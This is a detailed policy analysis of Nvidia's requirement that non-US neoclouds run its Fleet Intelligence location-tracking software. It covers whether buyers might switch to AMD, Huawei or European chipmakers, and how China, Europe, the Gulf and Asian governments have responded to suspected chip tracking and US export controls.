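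US export rules can also apply to Huawei's chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that companies had probably made the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in violation of those rules, and that anyone who used the chips without permission risked penalties. The bureau first announced that using them anywhere in the world broke US rules, but it soon softened the wording. The warning is based on the claim that the chips depend on American technology. CSIS mentions one reason for suspicion, an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

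The US government would struggle to punish a foreign ministry for using an Ascend chip on its own premises. A neocloud has more to lose, because installing 1,000 Ascend chips alongside 10,000 from Nvidia would put its access to the Nvidia chips at risk. A neocloud in Malaysia would also need a license from the same bureau that could penalize it each time it wanted more Nvidia chips. Huawei is therefore a more realistic option for a buyer willing to give up American chips altogether than for one who wants a second supplier.

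Besides the slogan "tracking-free", Flynn's March article in DQIndia gives two reasons to take Chinese competition seriously: Chinese AI companies are courting governments in developing countries, and Chinese telecom companies have sold sensitive systems to US partners. Both show that some governments are willing to rely on Chinese technology. But a company can give an AI model to another customer at almost no cost, and telecom equipment needs far fewer cutting-edge chips than an AI data center. Customers willing to buy Chinese chips will matter more to Nvidia once Huawei can supply them.

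Other Chinese chipmakers, such as Biren and Moore Threads, might offer the same political advantages as Huawei. CSIS describes them as part of China's effort to become self-sufficient in AI, so they too have an enormous home market to supply first.

### European and Israeli makers

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, the four countries that CSIS expects to gain, have strong chip industries, but these mostly make products other than AI chips. The Dutch company ASML builds machines for chipmakers, and Germany's Infineon is best known for chips that manage electrical power and chips for cars. Both sell to the AI industry, but a ministry can't train a model on their products.

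The companies that do design AI chips are small or specialized. Axelera, in the Netherlands, has focused on chips for cameras, factory equipment and other devices outside data centers. VSORA, in France, has designed a data-center chip for inference, which could suit a hospital that only wants to run finished models. VSORA would need years of sales and software work before it could compete with Nvidia to supply a large computing center.

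Israel has more experience with data-center chips, but American companies own much of its industry. In 2019 Intel bought Habana Labs, which developed the Gaudi line of AI accelerators. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, whose networking technology now connects Nvidia's GPUs. A buyer who chose Gaudi to avoid American control would be buying from Intel. NextSilicon remains independent but has aimed its accelerator mainly at scientific supercomputing.

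These companies also can't promise freedom from American law. European and Israeli designers generally rely on TSMC to make their most advanced chips, and TSMC uses American equipment. A foreign-made chip can fall under US export law if its makers used certain American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept this provision's worldwide reach. A French chip sold to a German hospital would normally need no US license, but a powerful enough one might need a license if it were sold to a neocloud in Malaysia.

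The November rule could also make production harder. Factories have to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips in the most tightly controlled category, unless US authorities have approved or authorized the designer or unless the factory can show otherwise. The rule narrows the ways a factory can show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located. A startup that isn't on an approved list could face delays that AMD wouldn't.

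CSIS may still be right in the long run. A European government could pay for a domestic chip for political reasons, as governments do with fighter jets, and the most sensitive work may not need many chips. But a buyer choosing a supplier in December 2026 can't base a large AI project on a company that might be able to make enough chips in 2032.

### Whether rivals would advertise or copy

A rival whose chips lack tracking can advertise that to attract customers, or it can add tracking to please the US government. Huawei has strong reasons to advertise the lack of tracking, because it gains nothing from American export approvals and because doubts about American chips help Chinese policy even if Huawei can't fill many orders.

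AMD has a harder choice about whether to advertise that its chips can't be tracked. Foreign neoclouds that resent Fleet Intelligence are obvious sales prospects, but AMD needs licenses to sell to some of them. Promising that nobody could locate its chips would also help members of Congress who want a tracking law make their case. And as long as AMD can sell everything it makes, attracting another unhappy Nvidia customer mostly means making an existing customer wait longer. AMD will be more tempted to advertise if its supply catches up with demand.

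Shilov (2026), in *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'*, reports that restricted AMD radar chips were apparently available in China. A crowdfunding project had allegedly been quoted $1,000 for a chip that normally costs $36,000. AMD blamed diversion. The chips were not AI accelerators, but the episode gives AMD a reason to show that it knows where its products go.

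An optional location-check tool would probably suit AMD best. Suppose, with invented figures, that AMD sells $1 billion of chips a quarter to foreign neoclouds, $400 million of it in countries where it needs a license. If location checks sped up approvals enough to raise sales in those countries by 10%, AMD would gain $40 million. If it made the checks compulsory everywhere and lost 5% of the other $600 million in sales, it would lose $30 million. AMD could keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss by letting buyers choose. It could also require the checks only where it needed a license.

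This depends on the government rewarding chipmakers for including the checks. If officials approved AMD's exports just as quickly without them, AMD would have no reason to add them. If officials began to favor Nvidia's customers because Nvidia could show where its chips were, AMD would be under pressure to copy Nvidia within months. A buyer who had switched to AMD purely to avoid tracking would then have paid to switch but avoided tracking only briefly, unless AMD had promised in the contract not to add it.

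Google could copy Nvidia even more easily, because it could adapt the system it already uses for its own chips. It has little need to do so while it mostly rents out its TPUs, but if it sold them to foreign neoclouds, it would face the same questions about smuggling as Nvidia.

American companies may also want help from the government. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) reports that federal help under a US program to promote AI exports comes with conditions and, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that participants could include Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Any company that wants this help has a reason not to market its chips as a way around US oversight, even before a law requires it to track them.

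## What happened when Nvidia made location checks compulsory

Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds run Fleet Intelligence is the closest test so far of whether buyers would switch to rival chipmakers, because it covers Nvidia's chips but not AMD's, and no law yet imposes the same requirement on both companies. But as of December 5, 2026, buyers had known about it for only five days, and several other events had disrupted Nvidia's foreign business in the previous month.

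### From optional tool to condition of purchase

Fleet Intelligence began in December 2025, when Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would show data center operators which of their GPUs were overheating, drawing too much power or producing errors. Nvidia's product page at the time called it GPU Health. The company presented it as a way to increase uptime and did not mention smuggling.

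Journalists noticed that the software could also locate chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an optional tool might do little to stop smugglers, who could decline to install it. Nvidia couldn't switch off any chips it found in China this way, but it could probably use the records to work out how they got there.

In May 2026 Nvidia made the service generally available for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia had developed it with feedback from early users, including the neoclouds Lambda and IREN.

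The first known compulsory location checks were in Southeast Asia. On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers there had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The report did not describe a ban on selling chips to companies that refused.

Just over three weeks later, on November 30, Nvidia announced that it "will require" neocloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. By then Nvidia had little reason to argue that tracking was impractical, and Representative Foster says its representatives had already conceded in private that it was feasible.

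Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News noted that the company also hadn't named the GPU models covered or explained what would happen to operators that declined. A neocloud signing an order in December therefore can't tell whether the requirement will apply to chips it already owns, or whether it would lose a discount, technical support or all future deliveries if it refused.

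### Which buyers the requirement covers

Nvidia has not defined a "non-US" neocloud. Nebius is based in the Netherlands but has data centers in the United States, while CoreWeave is American but has data centers in Europe. If the definition depends on where a company is headquartered, Nebius would have to run the software and CoreWeave wouldn't, even if their GPUs were in neighboring buildings.

A tenant could then avoid Fleet Intelligence without giving up Nvidia's chips. Suppose a German software company rents 200 GPUs from a Dutch neocloud and doesn't want Nvidia to receive data about them. It could move to CoreWeave, or to Microsoft, which the requirement presumably doesn't cover because it is a hyperscaler. The Dutch neocloud would lose a customer, but Nvidia would lose nothing because the company would still be using its chips. Some tenants who dislike the feature may therefore move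 from foreign neoclouds to American clouds.

The wording also seems to leave out ministries, banks and hospitals that buy GPUs for their own use, including many of the customers ITI and CSIS expected to leave. The closest it comes to covering government buyers may be state-backed companies that rent out computing, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, if Nvidia counts them as neoclouds. Even if all foreign neoclouds accept the software, it will still be unclear what a defense ministry would do.

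Neoclouds are also in a weaker position to refuse than hyperscalers, which can often fall back on chips of their own.

### What the software collects

The operator installs a small background program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent reads each GPU's utilization, memory use, power draw, temperature and errors, and checks the links between GPUs. It also records details of the server, including its processor, disks, network connections and operating system. It sends this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator views the results on a dashboard.

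According to Nvidia, the agent collects only data on the state of the machine and cannot change its settings. Nvidia's description of the data collected does not mention a tenant's model or training data. Nvidia has published the source code, and operators can save a sample of the output to check what the agent would send.

The agent is free. According to Nvidia's *Usage* manual, it should use less than 500 MB of memory and less than 1% of the processor. A server with eight high-end GPUs often has about 2 TB of memory, so the agent would take up roughly 0.025% of it.

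The agent discloses much more than location. It continuously reports how busy each GPU is, so the program Nvidia made compulsory for checking location also meters use. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps its data for 365 days by default, although customers can change the period. If a neocloud asked for 5,000 more GPUs in June, the service could hold a record of how many of the neocloud's existing GPUs had sat idle since the previous summer.

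A neocloud might be able to limit the data the agent sends. The manual describes an option to turn off individual components of the agent, and Nvidia described the data in 2025 as "customer managed and customizable". Nvidia has not announced which components a foreign neocloud would have to leave on. A neocloud that objected to metering but not to location checks could reasonably ask to send only an inventory and a location. Nvidia's answer would show how much of the data it wants for the audits.

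### How it estimates a chip's location

The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", groups of machines in the same place. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide explains that the agent now supplies the zone, which the operator sets when enrolling the machine. An operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Kuala Lumpur", so the zone doesn't verify where the machine is. In 2025, Tom's Hardware took these zones as a sign that the software could detect where chips physically were.

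Signal delays provide a better check. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, summarizing a Reuters report, describes software that times communication between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. It estimates the location about as accurately as IP geolocation, which looks up an internet address in a database and usually gets the country right but often gets the city wrong. That accuracy would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one Johor data center from another.

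Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list separate location fields for a machine and for its compute zone. If the service fills in the machine's location from its own measurements, an auditor could compare the two fields and ask about any machine where they differ.

The service can also confirm that a GPU is a real Nvidia product. Once a day, or on request, the GPU signs a set of measurements with a key tied to the chip, and Nvidia's servers compare them with the correct values for genuine, unmodified firmware. The non-working replica servers described in the Super Micro indictment couldn't pass this check. But the check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The agent will run on Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, and on some older ones, but Fleet Intelligence can't check their signatures.

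This gap is serious because smugglers have been moving Hopper chips for years. Publishing the agent's code reassures honest buyers but also lets smugglers modify it. In principle, a server in Malaysia could run an altered agent that kept reporting for H100s after they had gone to China. Voltgrid News reports a warning that smugglers with enough money and skill might fake an approved location even for newer chips.

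### Who sees the records

The operator sees everything on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia also uses anonymous fault data from its customers to build tools that predict failures. Cloud tenants can have their own access, with alerts about the machines they rent.

The US government can use the service's records in audits, and later versions of the software made this easier. An operator can now download an inventory report that Nvidia has digitally signed, so an official who receives it can tell whether anyone has altered it since. Operators can set the service to remove offline machines automatically, but those machines still appear in inventory reports, and the service keeps a record of their removal.

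Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said whether the bureau will get data outside audits. Huang said in written testimony on December 3 that he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the US government, but he didn't specify which information. This is probably the most important detail still missing for a neocloud that doesn't mind an audit every year or two but would object to a permanent data feed.

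At the same hearing, Senator Tim Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Foreign buyers who already expected the checks to grow will have found some support in his opening statement.

The records may not have to go to Nvidia. The operator sets the address of the service the agent reports to, and the manual mentions switching to a different one. A company that both sides trusted could perhaps run the service, much as CSET recommends for location checks in general. Nvidia has not offered this to foreign neoclouds.

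### A contract and a program

The operator can turn off Fleet Intelligence, unlike the hardwired controls that Nvidia opposed in August 2025. One command stops the agent, and another removes the machine's credentials, after which it sends nothing more to Nvidia. The GPU keeps working in both cases.

Nvidia would have to enforce the requirement through its business relationship with buyers. Suppose a neocloud has received 5,000 GPUs and is waiting for 5,000 more. If it stopped the agent, the dashboard would show its machines going offline, and Nvidia could hold back the second delivery until they reappeared. At $25,000 per GPU, that delivery would be worth $125 million.

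A shell company that buys 1,000 GPUs, runs the agent for a month and then ships everything to China would have no future orders to lose. Nvidia would learn within days that the machines had stopped reporting, which is much better than finding out a year later, but the chips would still work in China. The requirement therefore puts more pressure on repeat buyers than on smugglers who plan to buy only once.

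The off switch lets an honest neocloud unenroll its machines, which limits its risk from later restrictions. If Nvidia added a workload check in 2028, the neocloud could unenroll its machines and keep using them, which a kill switch would not allow, though it would then be in a dispute with Nvidia.

The software can also run offline and save its data to files, which an isolated site could show to an auditor. But Nvidia couldn't time signals to a machine with no connection, so the files would contain only the operator's own account of where the chips were. Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that products are still there, and location checks at isolated sites would probably depend on those visits.

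### Early reactions

On the day of the announcement, Martin spoke to Richard Rudometkin, vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois-based Nvidia partner. The company set up an Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia after building a customer base in the region. Rudometkin said that if adopting Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approved for GPUs, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

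He was less happy about the new US licensing rules. He called them "another hurdle" and worried that they could end up "vilifying an entire region", because honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced new compliance requirements. He couldn't yet tell whether the rules would reduce his business or only slow it down.

His answer supports the view that buyers will accept a compulsory check if they get something for it. It also suggests that, in Malaysia, getting a license may matter much more than what data the software collects. But he sells chips to the companies that would have to run the software, so he gains from each approval without giving up any data of his own. He also promised to adopt the software only if it helped, and Commerce has not guaranteed that it will.

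Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised the tool in May for giving his research team a view of its whole GPU fleet "with minimal setup". Lambda is American, chose the software freely, and appeared in Nvidia's own blog post. His comment is decent evidence that the agent is easy to install, but not of how a European company would feel about being required to install it.

European buyers could easily have learned of the requirement as a control measure. On December 1, Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) reported that Nvidia was imposing traceability to counter evasion of American export restrictions. A year earlier, Nvidia had introduced much the same software for spotting overheating chips. A French neocloud that had installed it for that purpose might now have to explain it to its tenants.

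### What 100,000 monitored GPUs can show

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the number is growing. It has not published the total number of its GPUs in use, but its sales give a rough sense of scale. If each GPU brought in $60,000, twice the approximate price of a high-end chip to allow for networking and other equipment, Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data center revenue in the latest quarter would represent about 1.8 million GPUs. At that rate, Nvidia would sell 100,000 GPUs in about five days.

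Most of the older chips are still running, and Nvidia must have sold several million GPUs in the past year alone. So probably less than 3% of all its chips are monitored.

That comparison somewhat understates the tool's uptake, because hyperscalers have their own monitoring systems and little need for Nvidia's. Other customers spent $47.5 billion in one quarter, enough to buy about 790,000 GPUs, and the 100,000 monitored chips equal about 13% of that number. Nvidia's own DGX Cloud has "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, so the 100,000 presumably excludes most of those too.

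The figure does show that the software works at scale and that some operators found it worth installing. For a small neocloud, the software may even be a net benefit, which would leave no burden to weigh against the cost of leaving Nvidia. If an early warning kept ten B200s from sitting idle for a week, the neocloud would avoid losing about $13,000 in rent at the July 2026 on-demand price.

The low share is weak evidence of resistance. The service had been generally available for only about six months, and operators might have ignored it because they had their own tools or had never heard of it. The share doesn't show how many of those that didn't install it objected to sharing data with Nvidia.

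The number of monitored GPUs will soon be an even worse measure of what buyers want. If Nvidia reports 500,000 next year, the increase will include GPUs from both operators who like the tool and neoclouds that had no choice. It would be more useful to know what share of the GPUs sold to foreign neoclouds since the requirement took effect are still reporting six months after delivery.

### What else changed in November

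The November licensing rule may reduce Nvidia's chip sales in Malaysia and the other four countries even if nobody there objects to Fleet Intelligence. The rule also applies to AMD, so it could explain a fall in both companies' sales, but it would not by itself explain a neocloud switching from Nvidia to AMD.

Some restrictions apply specifically to Nvidia's chips. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia's chips told neoclouds they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia has also reportedly capped Chinese customers at 49% of its partners' business and demanded customer lists from those partners.

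These demands could easily matter more to a neocloud than a background program. For example, a neocloud in Singapore that earns 30% of its revenue from Chinese tenants would meet the 49% cap but not the sellers' condition, so it would have to give up that revenue or find other chips. If it ordered from AMD in January, an outsider might blame the location check, although the neocloud would have left anyway. Handing over customer lists would also give Nvidia the names of tenants, which many neoclouds would guard more closely than the location of a building.

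Nvidia's leadership was also in turmoil. Its board reportedly forced Huang to resign in mid-November, after news of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. The board reinstated him 11 days later. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought Nvidia chips, over smuggling to China. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. CRN reported early signs that the episode had unnerved customers, and later that Nvidia's partners thought his return brought stability. A buyer who added a second supplier in November may have been worried about Nvidia's leadership.

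Buyers who dislike the software may still stay with Nvidia because of shortages and because Congress may soon require checks on AMD's exports too. If few neoclouds leave over the next few months, they may have accepted the check, or they may have no better alternative.

The timing also makes it hard to tell what Nvidia expected. The company knows its customers better than any outside analyst, so its decision to impose the check suggests it didn't expect to lose many of them. But it announced the requirement three days before its chief executive faced angry senators, and it might have accepted some lost sales to avoid stricter rules.

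### What would count as leaving

Some of the likely news stories of 2027 would be much better evidence than others that the check had driven orders to a rival:

| Possible observation | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| A neocloud that had bought only Nvidia chips takes delivery of AMD chips and gives Fleet Intelligence as the reason | Yes. A threat to switch would be weaker evidence, because it might be a bid for a discount. |
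| A European public tender excludes chips that report to their maker, and a bid based on AMD chips wins | Yes, if a bid based on Nvidia chips could otherwise have won. |
| Tenants leave a Dutch neocloud for Nvidia chips at CoreWeave or Microsoft | No. The neocloud loses business, but Nvidia doesn't. |
| A neocloud buys used Nvidia GPUs to avoid the requirement | Partly. Nvidia loses a sale, but no rival gains one. |
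| A neocloud with many Chinese tenants switches to AMD or Huawei | Not without other evidence, because Nvidia's sellers may have refused to supply it. |
| Nvidia's sales in Malaysia fall | No. The licensing rule could explain it. |

The best group to watch is European neoclouds with no Chinese parent and few Chinese tenants. They have to run Fleet Intelligence, but the licensing rule and the limits on Chinese business hardly affect them. American neoclouds are a useful comparison because they face the same shortages and read the same news about Huang but don't have to run the software.

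Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia's share of new orders fell from 90% to 84% among those European neoclouds between 2026 and 2027, and from 90% to 88% among American ones. The 2-point fall common to both groups would probably reflect better chips from AMD or a wish for a second supplier. The other 4 points in Europe would be a rough estimate of the check's effect, though they would also include the effect of anything else that changed only in Europe, such as new subsidies for buying from other suppliers.

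Rental prices might change before orders do, because a tenant can often move within weeks, while a neocloud orders its chips months ahead. If Dutch neoclouds had to rent out B200s for 5% less than CoreWeave charged for the same chips nearby, and the gap had opened only after the software became compulsory, the discount would reflect how much tenants disliked the software. On a $7.80 hourly rent, 5% is 39 cents, which is far more than the software costs to run but much less than the $2.86 an hour that a neocloud would lose by choosing AMD at July 2026 prices.

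## How governments have responded to suspected tracking and US control

ITI and CSIS expected governments to be among the first buyers to leave Nvidia, but Nvidia's new requirement doesn't cover most of them. Governments have, however, had since the summer of 2025 to react to the idea of American tracking. China has cut its purchases drastically, only partly because of concerns about tracking. No American ally is publicly known to have moved an AI chip order away from Nvidia because of such concerns.

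### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within US export limits. It has much less computing power than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it good at inference. The Trump administration effectively banned it in April 2025, then let sales resume in July.

On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors. Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied the allegations the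 same day.

The summons itself was mild, with a likely maximum fine of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse for Nvidia, but the regulator had not opened one. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, seven weeks after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products.

Officials then wrote to Chinese companies to discourage them from using the H20, according to a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished on August 12. Some letters asked why a company bought H20s instead of local chips and whether it had found any security problems in them. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work but was not an outright ban.

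In September the regulator went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China, and to cancel their orders. Wu, Leng and Bradshaw (2025) reported in *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* that several had planned to buy tens of thousands. By early November the government had also told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

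Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. According to VectorShift, Nvidia sold about $50 million of them in the quarter to October, less than 0.1% of its revenue. The American ban explains the initial fall, and Beijing's pressure probably explains why sales did not recover once the ban ended.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing was slow to let the chips in. Global Trade Alert (2025), which keeps a running list of trade measures, dates a reported Chinese restriction on H200 purchases to January 14, 2026. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of several hundred thousand H200s, subject to conditions.

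The US government had approved the sale of 272,000 accelerators to Chinese customers by May, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). But in mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible.

ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, under import licenses that China granted case by case. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its US license, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that this usually meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

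By November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting idle in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). That number may be too high, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, or about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on November 18 that Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

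### Security fears and industrial policy

China's security worries may well have been sincere. US officials were exploring location checks, and China had already kept Tesla cars and iPhones out of some sensitive places for security reasons. A government that restricts American phones in its ministries might also restrict American GPUs there, whatever it thought of its own chipmakers.

But Beijing was already promoting domestic chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were urging companies to choose them over the H20, eight months before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. China also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 didn't meet.

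Before the September 2025 order on the RTX Pro 6000D, regulators summoned Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to report how their chips compared with the ones Nvidia could legally sell in China. They concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. An executive at one technology company told Wu and colleagues that it was now "all hands on deck to build the domestic system".

Pride seems to have mattered too. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television in July that the US wanted China to keep using America's fourth-best chip. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cited a *Financial Times* report that Chinese officials found his remarks "insulting" and that three agencies then pushed domestic chips harder. Fudzilla quoted a source close to the regulators as saying the remarks gave them "one more reason" to do so.

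AMD had no part in the alleged tracking, but China's measures affected it too. The August pressure extended to AMD's accelerators, though it isn't clear that any letter named an AMD chip, and the November rule covered every foreign maker. If Beijing's main worry had been a feature found only on Nvidia's chips, it could have steered companies to AMD.

Lennart Heim of RAND, a US think tank, told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be using regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market big enough to absorb Huawei's output, while still letting companies buy H20s to meet the remaining demand. The import licenses of 2026 fit that description well. Security fears probably explain the rules on sensitive government work, while industrial policy probably explains most of Nvidia's lost sales.

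Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips. Officials in the Biden administration had estimated that losing the H20 would make running advanced models three to six times as expensive for these companies. Even the users with the most to fear from an American tracker wanted the chips. In October 2026, a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The university may have planned to run them offline.

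Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, which is why Nvidia has reportedly capped how much of its partners' business can come from them. So tracking gave regulators a reason to act, but it doesn't seem to have deterred many companies that were free to choose.

### Why China says little about allies

The US wants location checks mainly to find chips in China. A German ministry whose chips are in Germany has nothing to hide from such a check, but the check could expose a Chinese company running smuggled chips.

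China's government also has options that Germany's lacks. It can tell private companies what to buy without publishing a law, and it can promote Huawei, even if Huawei can't make enough chips. If Germany told its companies to give up American accelerators, they would have no domestic supplier.

China couldn't count on American supply. The US government banned sales of the H20 to China and then allowed them again within about three months, so a Chinese company had good reason to look for another supplier even if it was certain the chip had no tracker. Allies also worry about being cut off, but few have had the US block a product they had already ordered.

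China is an extreme case because its government distrusts the US, has a domestic industry to protect, and can enforce its preferences. Buyers in countries where these factors are weaker should be less likely to leave Nvidia. Even in China, most companies waited for an order before giving up Nvidia's chips, rather than doing so as soon as they heard about tracking. That gives less reason to expect companies in allied countries to leave on their own.

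### Europe

European governments have often complained about their dependence on American technology, and some have acted to reduce it. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been replacing Microsoft's office software with open-source programs. France said in January 2026 that its civil servants would stop using Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027 and switch to a French video service. The EU proposal that Flynn cited to the Senate concerned cloud services.

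One European policy that does extend to chips is the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which the European Commission published in October 2025 to score bids on a cloud contract worth up to €180 million over six years. The supply chain counts for 20% of the sovereignty score, including where the main hardware comes from and whose law governs the firmware, so a bidder using American GPUs could lose points.

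It would lose about as many with AMD's GPUs as with Nvidia's, though, because both companies are American, so a European rule based on nationality gives a cloud company little reason to switch between them. A rule against chips that report to their maker would give it one, but none of the best-known European sovereignty measures contains such a rule. The contract is also small. Even if bidders spent all €180 million on GPUs, that would be about €7.5 million a quarter, while Nvidia earns tens of billions of dollars.

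Publicly funded European computers nearly all use American accelerators:

| Computer | Country | Accelerators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | Finland | About 12,000 AMD MI250X | Ordered in 2020 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | Opened in 2023 |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | Opened in July 2025 |
| JUPITER | Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | Opened in September 2025 |
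| Blue Lion | Germany | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Due in 2027 |
| Alice Recoque | France | AMD MI430X | Chips announced in November 2025 |

Two of the six orders went to AMD, but neither is evidence that location checks drove buyers away. Finland's LUMI project chose AMD five years before the Chip Security Act, and Alice Recoque's suppliers announced that it would use AMD chips a month before Nvidia introduced even its optional monitoring service. Both orders do show that AMD can win large public contracts in Europe, so a government that objected only to Nvidia would have a realistic alternative.

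In 2025 the French state agreed to buy the Atos supercomputer business, which is building Alice Recoque, to keep it in French hands. France still accepted American accelerators for the machine. The EU has funded European chip designs, including up to €61.6 million for Axelera, but has not required its supercomputing centers to use European accelerators.

Private companies that advertise European sovereignty also buy from Nvidia. Deutsche Telekom built its Industrial AI Cloud in Munich around about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. Mistral, the French AI developer, chose 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for a computing service that it promoted as an alternative to American clouds. These companies and their customers seem to think sovereignty means that a European company runs the data center under European law, and they have treated the maker of the chip as less important.

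That could change if the chips start sending data to Nvidia. Both companies rent out computing, so Nvidia may count them as foreign neoclouds and require them to run Fleet Intelligence. Mistral would then have to tell customers who chose it for its independence that an American company receives data on how busy its GPUs are. Neither company has publicly said it would change supplier.

### The Gulf

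The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted much heavier conditions than a location check. In 2023 G42, an Emirati AI company, began removing Huawei equipment to reassure the US government. Its chief executive said it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement that the American and Emirati governments backed.

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised stronger protections against the diversion of American technology. That November, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. At $30,000 a chip, each approval was worth about $1 billion. The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but didn't publish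 the details.

The chief executive of Humain, a Saudi state company, has reportedly promised not to buy from Huawei. For a buyer that values its independence, that is a bigger concession than accepting a location check, because it limits what else the company can buy.

The Gulf purchases are strong evidence against the claim that governments will refuse American chips as soon as conditions are attached. They are weaker evidence about a feature found only on Nvidia's chips, because the UAE would need a US license for AMD's chips too and could not have escaped the conditions by switching. Humain has agreed to buy from AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, and could shift some of its orders if one company's chips became more intrusive than the others'.

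Saudi Arabia still uses Chinese technology. Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and the state oil company Aramco has run DeepSeek's AI models in its data center. Huawei had also offered small numbers of AI chips in the Gulf, but no sale was known by mid-2025. Gulf governments seem willing to use Chinese cloud services and models, but the AI chips they buy in large numbers are American.

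### Asia

Malaysia responded to American worries by requiring companies, since July 2025, to give at least 30 days' notice before exporting or reshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin. The government apparently preferred some monitoring to the risk of losing access to the chips, and Rudometkin said his customers there had the same preference.

Other Asian governments kept buying Nvidia chips during the H20 dispute. In August 2025, three weeks after the summons, the Japanese research institute RIKEN announced that it would work with Nvidia on the GPUs for its next flagship supercomputer. In October, South Korea's government and several Korean companies announced plans for more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. About 50,000 of these were for government-backed projects and would cost around $1.5 billion at $30,000 per GPU.

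Korean and Japanese officials could have read about the American tracking bill and China's accusations before they committed to buying Nvidia chips. But Nvidia had not yet made any location check compulsory, so their orders show only that suspicion and a pending bill were not enough to deter them.

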